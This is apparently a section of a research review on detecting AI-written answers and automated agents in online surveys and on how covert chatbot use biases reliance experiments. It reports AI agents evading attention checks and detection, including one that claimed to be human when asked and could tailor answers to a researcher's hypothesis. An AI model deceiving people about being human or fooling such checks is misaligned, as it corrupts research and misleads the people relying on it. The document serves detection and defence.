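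Researchers' impressions are a poor guide to how common AI-written answers are. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed AI use. That share could be too high, because people worried about the problem were probably more likely to respond, or too low, because some researchers may have missed AI use in their data. Among the 44, 57 per cent had excluded the affected answers and 14 per cent had kept them without any special treatment. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in the survey.

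### Which checks catch which respondents

Inattentive participants click through without reading. Participants who use AI may read carefully and ask for help with one question, or may paste in AI answers to every question. An automated respondent is a program that opens the survey, chooses the answers and submits them on its own. Other participants are people who lie about who they are. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes an investigation which found that apparent bots were often people abroad with poor English, and that people were buying and selling Mechanical Turk identities.

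Standard attention checks were designed to catch inattentive people. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, showed that they work poorly against automation. He built a program that answered as an invented person with a consistent age, income and education, and that kept track of its earlier answers. It passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 attention-check trials. When instructed to type 17 if human or the first digits of pi if an AI system, it always typed 17.

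Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that Westwood's program only completed surveys that a person had given it. To contaminate real studies, it would also have to get an account on a platform, build up a history and avoid the platform's checks on devices and behaviour. This is a fair limit on what Westwood showed. One co-author of the reply works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so both have an interest in the answer.

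Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tested the platforms directly in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 checks on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, then kept the five that agents often failed and people rarely did. One check looked for unnatural typing, and another used questions that AI can answer but few people can. Two used instructions hidden in transparent text, which software reads but people don't see. The fifth was reCAPTCHA, which scores how human a visitor's behaviour looks.

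| Source of participants | People | Failed at least one of the five checks |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

The failure rate on Prolific did not differ significantly from the in-person rate. A person who looks up an answer or pastes text can also fail the checks, so not every failure comes from an automated respondent. The checks may also miss people who use AI for only part of the survey. They caught every agent that worked alone, whether its instructions were ordinary or more evasive, but only two thirds of the runs in which a person helped the agent ChatGPT Atlas.

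An expert who knew the detection checks in advance built an agent that evaded the four he tried to beat, but it cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) tested nine agents, including three that ran on their own computer for only the cost of electricity. Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check caught them all. The agents differed most clearly from people in their open-ended answers. Cheap agents have so far been detectable, but that could change quickly.

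The table combines these results with those of Xu and Malkin, who also tested three commercial agents in February 2026.

| Check | Inattentive person | Person using AI | Automated respondent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple attention check | Often catches | Misses if the AI answers it | Mostly misses |
| Comprehension question | Often catches | Sometimes catches: 33% of flagged people failed one, against 9% of others | Probably misses |
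| Completion time | Catches people who rush | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| Typing and pasting records | Mostly misses | Catches pasted text, but not a choice made on a chatbot's advice | Catches many agents |
| Question about AI use | Catches some random clicking | Catches the few who admit it | Catches some commercial agents |
| Hidden instructions | Misses | May catch people who copy the whole page | Catches some agents |
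| Identity check | Misses | Misses | Makes it harder to run many accounts |

Completion time is a less reliable sign of AI use than researchers assume. Among the 44 researchers who had noticed AI use, 64 per cent named unusually fast answers as a sign. But the people Xu and Malkin flagged took a median of ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, although this difference was not significant. Copying questions into a chatbot takes time, but in the summarising task, where writing an answer unaided was slow, people who admitted using AI finished faster.

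Simple open-ended questions can be more revealing. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 people flagged by Xu and Malkin named a scientist or technologist, compared with one of the other 153. Such patterns will change as models do, and some people sincerely give these answers, so researchers should not withhold pay because of them.

### How covert AI use distorts a reliance experiment

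Many experiments compare people who have an AI with people who don't. If some of the "no AI" group secretly use a chatbot, the groups become more alike. Suppose a share c of that group gets the full benefit of the study's AI, while the group with AI is unaffected. Then:

measured effect = true effect × (1 − c)

required sample = original sample ÷ (1 − c)²

The table uses the earlier example of a 10-point accuracy benefit, which takes 63 people per group to detect. The shares are only illustrative because they come from surveys and a writing task, not from reliance experiments.

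| Share of the control group using AI | Measured benefit | Sample multiplied by | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (all types of study on Prolific) | 9.9 points | 1.02 | 65 |
| 8% (drone survey on Prolific) | 9.2 points | 1.18 | 75 |
| One third (summarising task on Prolific) | 6.7 points | 2.25 | 142 |
| 83.7% (drone survey on Mechanical Turk) | 1.6 points | about 38 | about 2,360 |

Researchers can make up for the loss of power at 8 per cent by recruiting about a fifth more people, but at 83.7 per cent the experiment is hardly worth running. In both cases, the estimate of the benefit remains too low even with more participants.

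The formula matches a simulation that Sehgal and colleagues cite, in which AI use by 10 per cent of participants reduced an effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations. But it assumes that the outside chatbot helps exactly as much as the study's AI. Researchers often make their AI wrong on a third or half of the cases, so a commercial chatbot may be much better. The more general version is:

measured effect = benefit of the study's AI − c × benefit of the outside AI

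Suppose people are right 60 per cent of the time alone, 70 per cent with the study's AI and 90 per cent with a chatbot. If a third of the control group use the chatbot, the control group also reaches 70 per cent, and the study's AI appears useless. If more than a third use it, the study's AI appears harmful. (These numbers are invented.)

Measures of reliance can be wrong even when everyone in the experiment receives advice. Suppose a participant in a two-step experiment gets her first answer from a chatbot. If she then keeps that answer despite wrong advice from the experiment's AI, she gets a high score for relative self-reliance. The researchers credit her own judgement, although she was following the chatbot.

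Participants' use of chatbots can make overreliance on a study's AI look rarer than it is. If participants follow wrong advice 40 per cent of the time, but a fifth of them instead follow a chatbot that is always right, the measured rate falls to 32 per cent. Overreliance can look more common than it is if the chatbot makes the same mistakes as the study's AI, for example because both use the same model. A participant who copies the chatbot's wrong answer may then seem to have reached it independently.

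Random assignment does not solve the problem of AI-written answers, because participants who are not given an AI have more reason to look for one. Excluding suspected AI users may therefore remove more people from the control group than from the group given an AI, so researchers should report how many they flagged in each.

Automated respondents can bias results in either direction. If their answers don't depend on which version of the study they are in, they shrink the measured effect. But Westwood's program could infer a researcher's hypothesis and produce answers that supported it.

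### What platforms have done

Amazon permanently closed Mechanical Turk on 30 September 2026, according to its page *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). The company gave no specific reason, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026). Because the platform has closed, its high rates of suspected AI use matter mainly for judging experiments from its last few years. Researchers who want to repeat an older Mechanical Turk study now have to use another platform and different participants.

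Prolific checks participants' identity documents and offers its detector for open-ended answers. Identity checks make it harder to run many automated accounts, but a verified person can still use a chatbot. Workers who use AI also face little risk of losing pay. In the records that Sehgal and colleagues studied, researchers approved 99.6 per cent of the submissions with AI help. Where the instructions had clearly banned AI, researchers approved all 60 of the AI-assisted submissions on which they had decided payment.

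A platform could do more by combining evidence from many studies to identify in advance the workers who use AI most. The 5 per cent of workers who used ChatGPT most accounted for 64 per cent of the affected submissions, and excluding them would have reduced the overall rate of such submissions from 1 to 0.4 per cent. Platforms would need researchers to report suspicious answers, but 30 per cent of surveyed researchers who had noticed AI use took no action against the worker.

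Stricter verification can make samples less diverse. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) evaluated methods including matching respondents to a commercial voter file. A study that accepted only people with a match would lose many who are not registered to vote, and researchers can't use the method in the same way in countries without such files.

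### What researchers can do, and what it costs

The easiest step is to ask participants not to use AI and to ask afterwards whether they did. Commercial AI agents sometimes respect these requests. In Xu and Malkin's tests, Gemini refused to complete any version of the survey, and Claude refused all 30 times when the survey asked for answers without AI. Perplexity completed the survey in 7 of 30 attempts. People are less likely to comply, but a clear rule at least removes doubt about what the researchers want.

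Recording keystrokes and pasted text is inexpensive, but it takes away some privacy because the record includes text that participants typed and then deleted. It is also of little use when participants only click on answers. Window switching may indicate AI use in those tasks, but in the drone survey it missed many suspected AI users and wrongly flagged others.

When AI use is rare, many of the respondents flagged by even good checks will be human. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 respondents are automated, and the checks catch all 10 but also flag 2.4 per cent of the humans, the rate Zhang and colleagues found when testing people in person. The checks would flag 34 respondents, of whom 24 would be human. Excluding those 24 people would do little harm to most studies, but refusing to pay them would be unfair.

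Researchers can also choose tasks that are hard to hand over to a chatbot. The drone simulation and the air traffic task moved too fast for participants to consult one easily. *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (2025) describes a test with a number that people can see only because it moves against its background. In that study, 99.5 per cent of people read the number correctly and none of the AI models tested could. Newer models may be able to read it, and a person could still pass the test and then ask a chatbot about everything else.

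Such tasks suit questions about perception and monitoring. They can't replace experiments on loan applications, medical notes or legal files, where people need time to read. Showing the text as an image does little to stop participants from using chatbots, which can read images, and it excludes people who use screen readers.

Supervision offers the strongest protection against AI-written answers. Researchers can bring people into a laboratory, watch them over a video call, record their screens or require a browser that blocks other programs. These measures take more time and money and give participants less privacy. People who agree to them may be more patient or less concerned about privacy than those who refuse, and moving to a laboratory brings back the narrow samples that researchers went online to avoid.

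Researchers can compromise by supervising only some participants. If the online control group is much more accurate than a supervised group doing the same task, its members may have secretly used AI, though the two groups may also differ in ability. The comparison would be stronger if researchers recruited everyone from the same platform and chose at random whom to supervise.

For some questions, researchers can let the control group use AI or any other tool, as Bean and colleagues did in their study of medical advice. The experiment then measures what a particular chatbot adds to the tools people already have, which is often what a hospital or company wants to know. This design doesn't measure how well people decide without AI, and to interpret the result, researchers still have to record which tools participants used.
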